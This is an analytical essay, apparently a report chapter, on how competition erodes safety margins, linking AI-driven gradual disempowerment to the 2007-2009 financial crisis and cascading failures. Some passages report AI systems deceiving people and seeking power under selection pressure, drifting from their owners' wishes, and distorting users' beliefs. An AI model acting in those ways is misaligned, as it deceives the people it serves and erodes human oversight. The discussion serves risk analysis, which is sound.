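### Imitation, replacement and selection

Competitive pressure can lead the people in charge to copy a practice when they see a rival gain from it. Imitation can spread a practice quickly, whether it is cautious or reckless. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks.

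Replacement happens when somebody refuses to go along and a more willing person takes over the job, as the drip-bag manager's successor did. Shareholders can replace a cautious chief executive in the same way, and voters can replace a cautious minister. A law protecting employees who object would be fair to them, but it would not remove the pressure on whoever holds the post.

Selection can make the average firm more careless without anyone changing their mind or losing their job, because careful firms shrink and careless ones grow. This can be slow. If fully automated firms start with 1 per cent of a market and grow by 8 per cent a year while the others grow by 5, they need about 160 years to reach half of it. If they grow by 30 per cent a year instead, they need about 22 years. When the advantage is small, imitation and replacement probably cause most of the change, and there is time to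 pass laws.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a popular account of selection in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice, and Alexander uses the name for systems that continue even though everyone in them hates the system. In one of his examples, rats on an island with plenty of food spend their spare time making art. As the population grows, food runs short. Rats that give up art to find more food raise more young, and eventually no artists are left.

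Alexander names four things that have limited such sacrifices so far: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that companies and politicians succeed partly by pleasing customers and voters. He warns that technology could weaken the last of these. A company that can use robots does not need to attract workers, and people without wages cannot buy much.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applies the argument to AI systems themselves. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers try many designs and build on the successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armed forces to favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls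 such traits "selfish" when they expand the influence of AI at people's expense. A system could be selfish in this sense without malice, for example if it puts thousands of people out of work but has no internal representation of those people.

This argument's weakness is that people do much of the selecting. Farmers bred wild cattle to be docile, and companies that buy AI may likewise prefer honest, obedient systems. Selection will favour a harmful trait mainly when buyers can't see it, don't mind it or pass the harm on to someone else. One such trait is a tendency to tell falsehoods, which El and Zou's simulated audience could not check.

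### Whether the harm needs misaligned AI

In the comments under Critch's stories, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked why the companies' owners fare so badly. He argued that a company whose AI was aligned with its owners, meaning that it tried to do what they want, would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any rival. Competition might make the company reinvest most of its income, but the owners would still decide how to use the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them as other companies' AIs worked to secure electricity. Christiano concluded that the story requires AIs that could do much better for their owners, know it and don't care.

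Christiano also thought that a company could look after people and lose very little of its competitive position. Suppose everyone else reinvests 99 per cent of their income and one owner reinvests 95 per cent, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the world economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is only about 31 per cent, and the owner ends up nearly 7,000 times richer than at the start.

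Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without waiting for them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never manage to agree to do so. Critch added that a number very close to 1 is not the same as 1. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners valued and the losses compounded, almost nothing would remain after a million decisions.

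Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners content from day to day, while drifting further from what they want, is a central example of misalignment. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, added that aligned advisers would warn the leaders of the United States and China that they were about to die. Those governments are few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to enforce it. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance that a single power would take over the world at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures are his personal judgments from 2021.

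Christiano and Critch disagreed about how far a company would fall behind its rivals by staying under human control. Christiano thought the loss would be tiny once researchers had solved the technical problem of aligning an AI with the person it works for. Critch thought it would remain large, because even a short check takes time and rivals that skip it move first.

Christiano's argument about the Production Web is stronger than Critch's. Critch never shows how owners with faithful AIs would lose their companies' proceeds or the air they breathe. But his story about the boards explains how competition could lead companies to use AI that isn't faithful, and Shulman agreed that competition is the main reason anyone would give such systems so much freedom. Alignment is also far from solved. The model that OpenAI shelved in September 2026 failed the company's own alignment tests. For now, competition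 and misalignment can make each other worse, and reducing either would help.

Another commenter pointed out a gap in the objection. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. A faithful AI adviser would tell each shareholder to support a rule against pollution, but governments would still have to agree on the rule and enforce it. And people who own no shares would have no such AI working for them.

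### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. People influence these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also because the systems can't run without them. AI could remove this second kind of influence while leaving elections and shops in place.

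| | Why people matter now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Employers need workers, and shops need customers with wages. | AI does most of the work, and many people have less to spend. |
| **Culture** | People create it and pass it on. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out. | AI creates most of it, and a harmful idea can spread even if the people who believe it stop being productive. |
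| **State** | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. | AI companies provide the revenue, and machines do much of the policing and paperwork. |

None of these changes requires an AI that wants power. Employers, audiences and ministers could each choose AI because it is cheaper or better at the immediate task.

Today people can use their influence in one area to repair a loss in another. Suppose AI takes over most office jobs in a country. The former employees could strike, campaign for a new tax or vote for a party that promises one. But a strike would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work, and a campaign would need money that they no longer earned. If AI systems also wrote most of the news and entertainment, they would influence whether other voters saw a problem. A government that depended on AI companies for revenue would hesitate to upset them. Kulveit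 and colleagues fear that such losses could reinforce one another until nobody could reverse them.

This outcome may involve no deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over civilisation's direction. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Such an outcome would not meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but people without influence would be poorly placed to stop a later disaster.

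### A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes

Some governments already manage with little tax from their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the longer version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, compares the future it describes to "rentier states", which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. The usual theory is that rulers who need taxes must give taxpayers a say in return, while rulers with oil do not. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax, yet they had the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf until 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

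Political scientists disagree about how general this pattern is. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even at similar levels of income. Such comparisons can mislead, because oil states differ from others in many ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, some back to 1800, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

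In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that the effect began only around the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and took income that foreign companies had kept. Since then, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. There is stronger evidence that oil money helps existing autocrats survive than that it turns democracies into autocracies. This is mildly reassuring for democracies that grow rich from AI, but less so for people living under autocrats.

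People with little political power also aren't always poor. Another paper, *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, overstates the comparison when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent much of their oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies for their citizens. Those citizens have little say in government, but most are not destitute.

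Oil states still need people to serve as soldiers, police and clerks. A government with capable AI might not, so its citizens could have even less to bargain with than those of an oil state. On the other hand, oil money often goes straight to the government, whereas income from AI goes first to private companies, and the government has to find a way to tax it.

European countries tax wages more heavily than capital, so a shift from workers to machines can reduce their tax revenue even while the economy grows. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), automation raises output by 12 per cent, but deficits grow if public services expand with demand. Further automation of the public sector adds to the fiscal pressure in all but two EU countries. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably make the deficits larger.

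*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds a similar problem in Britain. Most of the lasting profit goes to the owners of the AI technology as licence fees. British companies deduct these fees from their taxable profits, so corporation tax collects almost nothing. A tax on robots also misses the fees, but a levy on AI revenue would reach them. The government could instead encourage more competition between AI developers, which would lower prices but leave little profit to tax.

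Automation might therefore make governments need their citizens' taxes more for some time. A government that solved the problem by taxing AI could share the gains with everyone, but it would also have income that doesn't depend on its citizens, the defining feature of a rentier state. *Position* recommends introducing such a tax before governments lose their reason to care about people. Introducing it early would help most if citizens also got a claim to the money that later governments could not easily cancel.

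Alaska shows how hard it is to give people a secure claim to a share of wealth. The state has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that the law did not guarantee the payment. Alaskans still received about $1,000 each, but they could vote, and people with less political influence might have kept less.

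### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that everyone would lose influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people could still have income without wages, because they would still own the companies. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. Humans would also still be the audience for culture and have money to spend on what they liked. Davidson accepts that most people might lose power, but he expects those who own capital, run AI companies or lead governments to keep theirs.

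Davidson sees the leaders as the hardest case for the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Only a few dozen people control the main AI companies and the most powerful states. With truthful AI to warn them, they would lose control only if they competed remarkably hard. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

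Kulveit replied that legal control can become a formality. The British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings had a large say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no say over the duties or the spending. Kulveit expects the AI systems in a ministry or a company to serve the institution, while the person nominally in charge approves what they propose. Share ownership is no more secure, because it lasts only as long as the state enforces it. *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (2026) argues that small shareholders in American companies already have less power than their formal rights suggest, because onerous rules deter them from putting proposals to a vote.

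Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after another struggle with Parliament. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. The British monarchy shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is poor evidence that rulers lose power without noticing or resisting.

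A commenter under *Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post about the paper, asked for a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AIs rather than with shareholders or dictators. Davidson tried to write one, in which about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell AIs that do not seek power but spend part of their effort on worthless goals of their own. People who use these AIs still get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify this trade-off. Companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, because few customers want it. Over decades, almost all resources go to things that no human values.

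Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. It also depends on AI being partly misaligned, which fits Christiano's objection. A concentration of power requires fewer assumptions and is more plausible. Power could still become concentrated without a plot if each company and government automated for its own reasons and most people gradually lost their bargaining power.

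### Whether AI advisers would warn people

Shulman's and Davidson's objections both rely on advisers that tell people where events are heading. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that a personal AI, loyal to its user, would help somewhat. But states and corporations would have AI agents too, so people would not necessarily gain influence relative to them. People also need more than a warning. The drip-bag firms understood their situation and still cut their stock. Advisers would help more if they could also arrange agreements and check that everyone kept them.

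People might also prefer an adviser that flatters them. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

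In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, and the kind of user who gives ratings may have changed. Developers who train models on user approval could unintentionally select for this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model used to score answers in Anthropic-style training, which was built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

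These figures come from individual conversations and mostly measure the potential for harm, not actual harm, so they do not show that societies are losing control of their institutions. But they do weaken the assumption that people with access to a truthful adviser will choose to listen to it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a person's goals stay the same, but growing reliance on an AI adviser can reduce what the person could achieve without it.

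### Resistance and repair

Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from better AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people might lose that chance. In its account, institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. Officials then get less practice at making those decisions, until they can no longer challenge the AI's choices. Nobody has yet observed the whole of this proposed sequence. A government could interrupt it by making officials decide some cases themselves, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

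Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but omit the feedback that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or their autonomy tend to organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The people AI displaces may be better able to resist than those workers were, because many are highly skilled. Jedlička expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most capable systems arrive, and thinks it could stop, reverse or redirect the process.

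The history is stronger evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023, when a strike of nearly five months won them limits on how studios could use AI. But a strike works only while employers need the strikers, and the studios still needed writers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will be most effective early, when the danger is hardest to see.

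Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Such differences might disappear if strict countries loosened their rules to avoid falling behind, as in Critch's third version of the Production Web. Whether they would have to depends on how much human control makes an economy less competitive, which Critch and Christiano disagreed about. If a large economy kept people in charge of its main institutions for years and lost little ground, that would be good evidence that the effect is small.

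## Why competition leaves too little spare capacity

Spare stock, backup equipment and cash reserves cost a company money, just as human control over decisions slows it down. A simple calculation shows why firms usually keep less spare capacity than everyone else would want.

A firm adds protection until the next unit would cost more than the loss the firm can expect to avoid. Suppose the next unit costs *c* and lowers the chance of a failure by *q*. A failure costs the firm *L* and other people *E*.

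In an invented example, a company processes card payments for shops. A backup system would cost it £3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a long outage from 10 to 5 per cent. An outage would cost the company £40 million, and would cost shops and their customers £160 million.

| | Worth buying if | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To the firm** | *c* < *qL* | 5% of £40m = £2m | £3m |
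| **To society** | *c* < *q*(*L* + *E*) | 5% of £200m = £10m | £3m |

The company declines the backup because buying it would mean losing £1 million a year, so society as a whole misses a gain of £7 million a year.

A court could make the company pay for everyone's losses, but a firm cannot lose more than it owns, however large those losses are. If the company owns £50 million, the backup saves it only 5 per cent of that, or £2.5 million, so it still declines. The backup would pay for itself only if the company had at least £60 million at stake. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* uses the same argument to explain why firms underinvest in resilience, which is a public good.

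A monopoly would decline the backup too, because this calculation doesn't involve a rival. Competition can shrink profits so much that a firm whose managers want the backup anyway can't afford to lose £1 million a year on it. But it can also make failure more expensive. If an outage drives away customers worth another £30 million, the firm stands to lose £70 million, and the backup saves it £3.5 million.

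Customers can leave a failed company only if a rival is still working. When an outage stops every payment company at once, none of them loses business to another. Competition may therefore reward a firm for being more reliable than its rivals but give it little reason to guard against a failure they would all share.

### Why the gap is hard to see

Reserves look wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong. Without the backup, the payment company has a 59 per cent chance of going five years without an outage, and in each of those years it reports £3 million more profit than it would with the backup. If outages happened once a century on average, the chance would be 95 per cent. An investor therefore can't easily tell from a five-year record whether a firm was well run or lucky.

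In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's interview *Charles Prince* (2010), the former chief executive of the American bank Citigroup describes the pressure this creates. (Congress set up the commission to explain the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.) Outside analysts forecast the bank's profits without knowing what the markets would do, and investors judged its managers against those forecasts. Prince and his colleagues compared results with the budget every day.

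Managers also have a reason to keep their reserves as small as their competitors' reserves. A manager who keeps more stands out in every good year, while one who keeps the same amount is harder to blame if the whole industry fails. The economist John Maynard Keynes made this point in 1931 when he joked that a "sound" banker is one who goes bankrupt in the usual way, along with everyone else.

### Efficient forests and unexpected sparks

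In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied why efficient systems often cope well with expected trouble but badly with anything else. The title is their term for systems that design or evolution has tuned to produce as much as possible despite a particular hazard.

Their main example is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The forester wants to maximise the average number of trees left after the fire. If trees grow at random, planting more than about 60 per cent of the squares leaves fewer trees after the fire, because most of the trees join into one huge patch. With well-placed firebreaks, the forester can plant far more densely and still have trees on over 90 per cent of the squares after an average fire. The best layout has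 small plots where sparks are common and large plots where they are rare.

To see the danger in a simpler case, suppose 96 per cent of fires start in the western half of a 100-hectare forest, and the forester can divide it into at most 12 plots. The best plan is to divide the west into ten plots of 5 hectares each and the east into two plots of 25.

| Average loss from one fire | Tuned plots | 12 equal plots |
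|---|---|---|
| Fires start where the forester expects | 5.8 hectares | 8.3 hectares |
| Fires start equally often in both halves | 15 hectares | 8.3 hectares |

The tuned forest does better until the pattern of fires changes, and then it does much worse. Carlson and Doyle found the same weakness in their model. They also found that a single tree growing in a firebreak could let a fire through, whereas small changes to a random forest made little difference.

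The model does not realistically represent any particular system. It has only one forester and no rivals, so it shows how efficiency can create hidden weaknesses, but not that competition causes them. Engineers often accept slightly less than the maximum output in exchange for a margin of safety. Competition matters because it can put a firm that does this at a disadvantage.

Keeping a safety margin may reduce average yield only slightly. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) gave the forester a strong dislike of large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger dislike, and no fire could destroy the whole forest. They expected such forests to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and unexpected sparks, but did not test this. They also warned that safety could reduce yield more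 in other models.

A forester who owned the whole forest would probably give up 2 per cent of the yield to avoid ruin. A company with little capital has less reason to do so, because its losses stop growing once it is bankrupt. In a price war, giving up 2 per cent of output may also eliminate its entire profit.

Adding backups doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Manheim points out that engineers optimise backups too, keeping only as many as they need for a planned level of reliability. The system then survives the faults they planned for but may not survive others.

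### The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009

Banks can earn more for their owners by borrowing more. Suppose two banks hold assets that earn 5 per cent a year, and their borrowing costs 4.5 per cent. The first has £10 of assets for every £1 of its owners' capital, a leverage of 10 to 1, and its owners earn 9.5 per cent a year on their capital. The second has a leverage of 40 to 1, and its owners earn 24.5 per cent. In calm years, the first bank looks badly run, although it is safer. But if the assets lose 3 per cent of their value, the first bank loses 30 per cent of its capital and the second is bankrupt.

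Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes one of the commission's measures, which put leverage at America's five big investment banks as high as 40 to 1 by 2007. Citigroup's leverage rose from 18 to 1 in 2000 to 32 to 1 at the end of 2007, partly because it took back assets it had kept off its balance sheet.

Much of the borrowing was also very short-term. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Bear Stearns had $11.8 billion of its own capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and it was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. Overnight loans were usually cheaper than long-term ones, but the lenders could refuse to renew them on any morning.

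Many banks had put this money into similar assets. They bought and sold bundles of home loans from all over the United States, expecting good loans in one region to make up for losses in another. Prince remembered colleagues telling him that house prices would have to fall 30 per cent nationwide before Citigroup had problems, a fall not seen since the Depression. Like the tuned forest, these bundles protected well against local trouble but poorly against a nationwide fall in prices.

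House prices eventually fell by roughly that much, but Citigroup was in trouble long before then. In October 2007, by Prince's account, credit rating agencies cut thousands of mortgage securities from the top grade almost to the bottom within days. Citigroup faced billions of dollars in losses, and Prince resigned in early November.

Lenders then began to withdraw. The commission reports that many no longer felt much safer when a borrower offered securities as collateral. According to New York Fed testimony, officials learned on the evening of 13 March 2008 that Bear Stearns expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning. JPMorgan Chase bought it with government assistance that the commission put at more than $29 billion. In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the insurer AIG nearly did, and credit markets seized up.

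The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that by January 2011, American households had lost nearly $11 trillion of wealth, and over 26 million people were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. About four million families had lost their homes.

### How much competition contributed

The clearest evidence of competitive pressure comes from Charles Prince, who was Citigroup's chief executive until November 2007. That summer he asked the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, whether regulators could order banks to take fewer risks, and Paulson's memoir also describes the conversation. Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that no large bank could stop making certain risky loans on its own, and that competition law prevented the banks from agreeing to stop together. But he was talking about loans to private equity firms, which buy companies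 largely with borrowed money, and he said his remarks had nothing to do with mortgages.

Mortgage lenders could also choose between regulators. Countrywide, a huge lender, worried that the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) would restrict a profitable type of loan that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. The commission reports that Countrywide moved to another regulator, which had been courting lenders and which Countrywide considered less intrusive. Susan Bies, then a Fed governor, recalled a fear that stricter rules would put the banks the Fed supervised at a disadvantage against other lenders.

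Other causes were at work too:

- **Fraud.** The FBI was warning by 2004 that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic, as the commission noted when it presented its report. Rivalry may have tempted some lenders to overlook false applications, but lying to get a loan pays without it.
- **Policy.** Interest rates were low, and the Federal Reserve failed to use its power to set mortgage standards. The most extreme leverage, 75 to 1 in the commission's figures as given in Worth's *Lessons from the Fall*, was at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies with government sponsorship. Investors assumed that the government would stand behind them.
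- **Misjudgement.** Banks such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch kept the supposedly safest mortgage securities because they believed their own models, the commission found. Lehman's managers repeatedly broke their own risk limits.

Misjudgement is a serious problem for any explanation based only on harm to others. Several banks ruined themselves by holding those securities, which a bank that understood the danger and cared only about its own profit would have sold.

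The commission's majority concluded that better regulation and management could have prevented the crisis. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, three of the dissenting members, objected that similar firms failed in European countries with stricter regulation. The three gave more weight to weak international standards for capital and cash reserves. Their comparison does not rule out competition as a cause, since European and American banks competed in many of the same markets.

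Competition therefore explains fairly well why thin reserves spread and why a cautious bank found it hard to keep larger ones. It doesn't explain why so many bankers thought house prices could not fall nationwide, and nobody has a reliable way to tell how much of the blame belongs to competition and how much to that belief.

### Why governments could stop the collapse

World output fell by a little over 1 per cent in 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, and grew again in 2010. This was far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is a fall of more than half that lasts over a decade.

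Governments could limit the damage from the 2008 financial crisis because the banks had run out of cash and trust, while farms, factories and power stations still worked. A central bank can create money within hours, but no government can produce drip bags or grain that quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street giant gets Fed bailout* reported that the Federal Reserve had used an emergency lending power for the first time since the Depression. The Fed also offered to lend $200 billion of government bonds in exchange for mortgage-backed ones.

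The government's rescues were also inconsistent. It saved Bear Stearns, let Lehman fail and then saved AIG, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission thought this inconsistency increased the panic. Rescues can also cause problems later, because lenders who expect the government to save a bank have less reason to care how small its reserves are.

### Why flying became safer

Commercial aviation is good evidence that competition need not erode safety. The US government stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, and price wars later drove several airlines out of business. Yet the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to a 2024 calculation by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The improvement began before 1978 and continued under competition, though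 better aircraft and training probably account for most of it.

Airlines differ from the banks of 2007 in three ways that matter for the payment company's calculation:

| | Airline crashes | Banks before 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible failures** | Everyone hears about a crash, and independent investigators publish its causes. | Banks hid some of their debts, and thin reserves raised profits for years. |
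| **Clear liability** | The airline loses an aircraft, owes compensation and pays more for insurance. | Much of the loss fell on workers, homeowners and taxpayers. |
| **Common rules** | Competing airlines must meet similar safety standards. | Firms doing similar business faced different rules, and some could choose their regulator. |

Airlines could not demand a safer version of the Boeing 737 MAX because they did not know about a flaw in its design. Boeing had told pilots almost nothing about new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that financial pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to the crashes.

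Airlines can also be safe without much spare capacity. In December 2022, a winter storm disrupted flights across the United States. Other airlines recovered within days, but Southwest's system for reassigning crews could not keep up, and the airline cancelled nearly 17,000 flights.

### Paying for reserves

Customers can pay for resilience if they know what they are getting. Civica, a non-profit company that American hospital groups founded in 2018, sells them essential medicines under long-term contracts and aims to hold about six months of stock. The hospitals in the drip-bag example could have done the same. But customers will pay only for the protection they receive themselves, so such contracts may not protect the wider public.

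Liability makes a firm take into account the losses it causes other people, and compulsory insurance helps when those losses exceed what the firm owns. An insurer can also inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But insurance works badly when many customers claim at once. AIG had sold protection on mortgage securities without enough reserves to pay if they collapsed together, so it needed rescuing.

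Capital rules make owners put more of their own money at risk and leave more of it to absorb losses. The United States had such rules before the crisis, but banks and investment firms came under different ones, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. After 2008, regulators from the main financial centres agreed to raise the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent, including a buffer. They also limited total leverage to about 33 to 1 and required large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

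A common capital requirement keeps a careful bank from losing business to a reckless one, at least among the banks it covers. Banks still have a reason to press for a looser requirement, because each would earn more for its owners with less capital. In November 2025, American regulators loosened a leverage limit for the largest banks, saying it discouraged those banks from trading government bonds.

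## How a local failure spreads

A bank or factory with thin reserves can fail after an ordinary shock. The extent of the wider damage depends on how other people rely on it for their work.

The simplest case is a system that needs all of its parts. If the parts fail independently, with chances *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on up to *F*ₙ, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ).

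Manheim uses this formula to show that a system can be far more fragile than its average part. If each of a system's 100 parts has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. Backups can greatly reduce this chance, but only if they don't share the weaknesses of the parts they replace.

| Design | Chance that one part and all its backups fail | Chance that the system fails |
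|---|---|---|
| No backups | 1% | 63% |
| One independent backup for each part | 0.01% | 1% |
| One backup, but 10% of each part's failures also disable it | 0.11% | 10% |
| Two backups, with the same shared causes | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| One backup, with shared causes cut to 5% | 0.06% | 5.7% |

If a tenth of a system's failures have a cause that also disables its backup, those failures account for nearly all the risk that remains with the backup in place. Adding a second backup with the same weakness therefore hardly helps, while halving the shared causes almost halves the risk. The five drip-bag companies all bought their valves from the same factory, so they were less reliable as backups for one another than they seemed.

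### Four routes

The most obvious way for a failure to spread is from one system to another that depends directly on it. A phone mast, for example, stops working when it loses electricity. A battery delays this, and the failure doesn't spread to the mast if the power returns before the battery runs out.

Overload can spread a failure to parts that did not depend on the one that failed. In a hypothetical example, five power lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and each is carrying 85. If one line fails, the other four have to carry about 106 each, so they fail too. If each had been carrying 75, the remaining four would have carried about 94 and stayed in service, but the lines' owners would have earned less on every ordinary day.

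A shared cause can disable parts of a system that are not connected to each other, so a map of who trades with whom may not show the danger at all.

People can also spread a failure by trying to protect themselves. Suppose every driver in a country buys half a tank of petrol a week. If news of a shortage leads them all to buy an extra half tank, sales double that week, even though nobody drives more. In September 2021 BP closed a handful of British filling stations because it lacked lorry drivers. Within days the Petrol Retailers Association said up to two-thirds of its nearly 5,500 members had run out of fuel.

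Governments hoard too. India and Vietnam restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008 to protect their own people, and importing countries rushed to buy. The world price roughly tripled in about six months, even though the world harvest was good. Each restriction helped the country that imposed it but made rice scarcer for the others. Each drip-bag firm's decision to cut its stock had a similar effect.

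### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have complex interactions, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, with so little slack between parts that a failure in one quickly reaches the next.

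Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The pumps supplying the steam generators with water stopped. Backup pumps started, but their water couldn't get through because workers had left valves in the pipes closed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room made this valve appear closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was manageable alone, but nobody had prepared for the combination.

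Perrow thought that such systems need to be managed in contradictory ways. Staff need strict procedures from the centre because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, but staff on the spot also need freedom to improvise because complex interaction produces surprises that no procedure covers. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons.

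Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. When the pace rose on the carriers, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and could expect praise for reporting their own mistakes. These organisations seemed to combine central control with local freedom.

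In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted the evidence better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

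Perrow's theory is hard to test, because it sets no date by which an accident must happen, and a long safe record could reflect skill or luck. But the Berkeley research is also a limited guide to competing firms. Unlike a navy, the firms in a supply chain have no single chain of command and can lose customers by paying for extra staff and training. Each firm therefore has reason to train only for failures that would cost it money.

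### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this kind of mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). In their model, each part of one network is paired with one part of the other. A part works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

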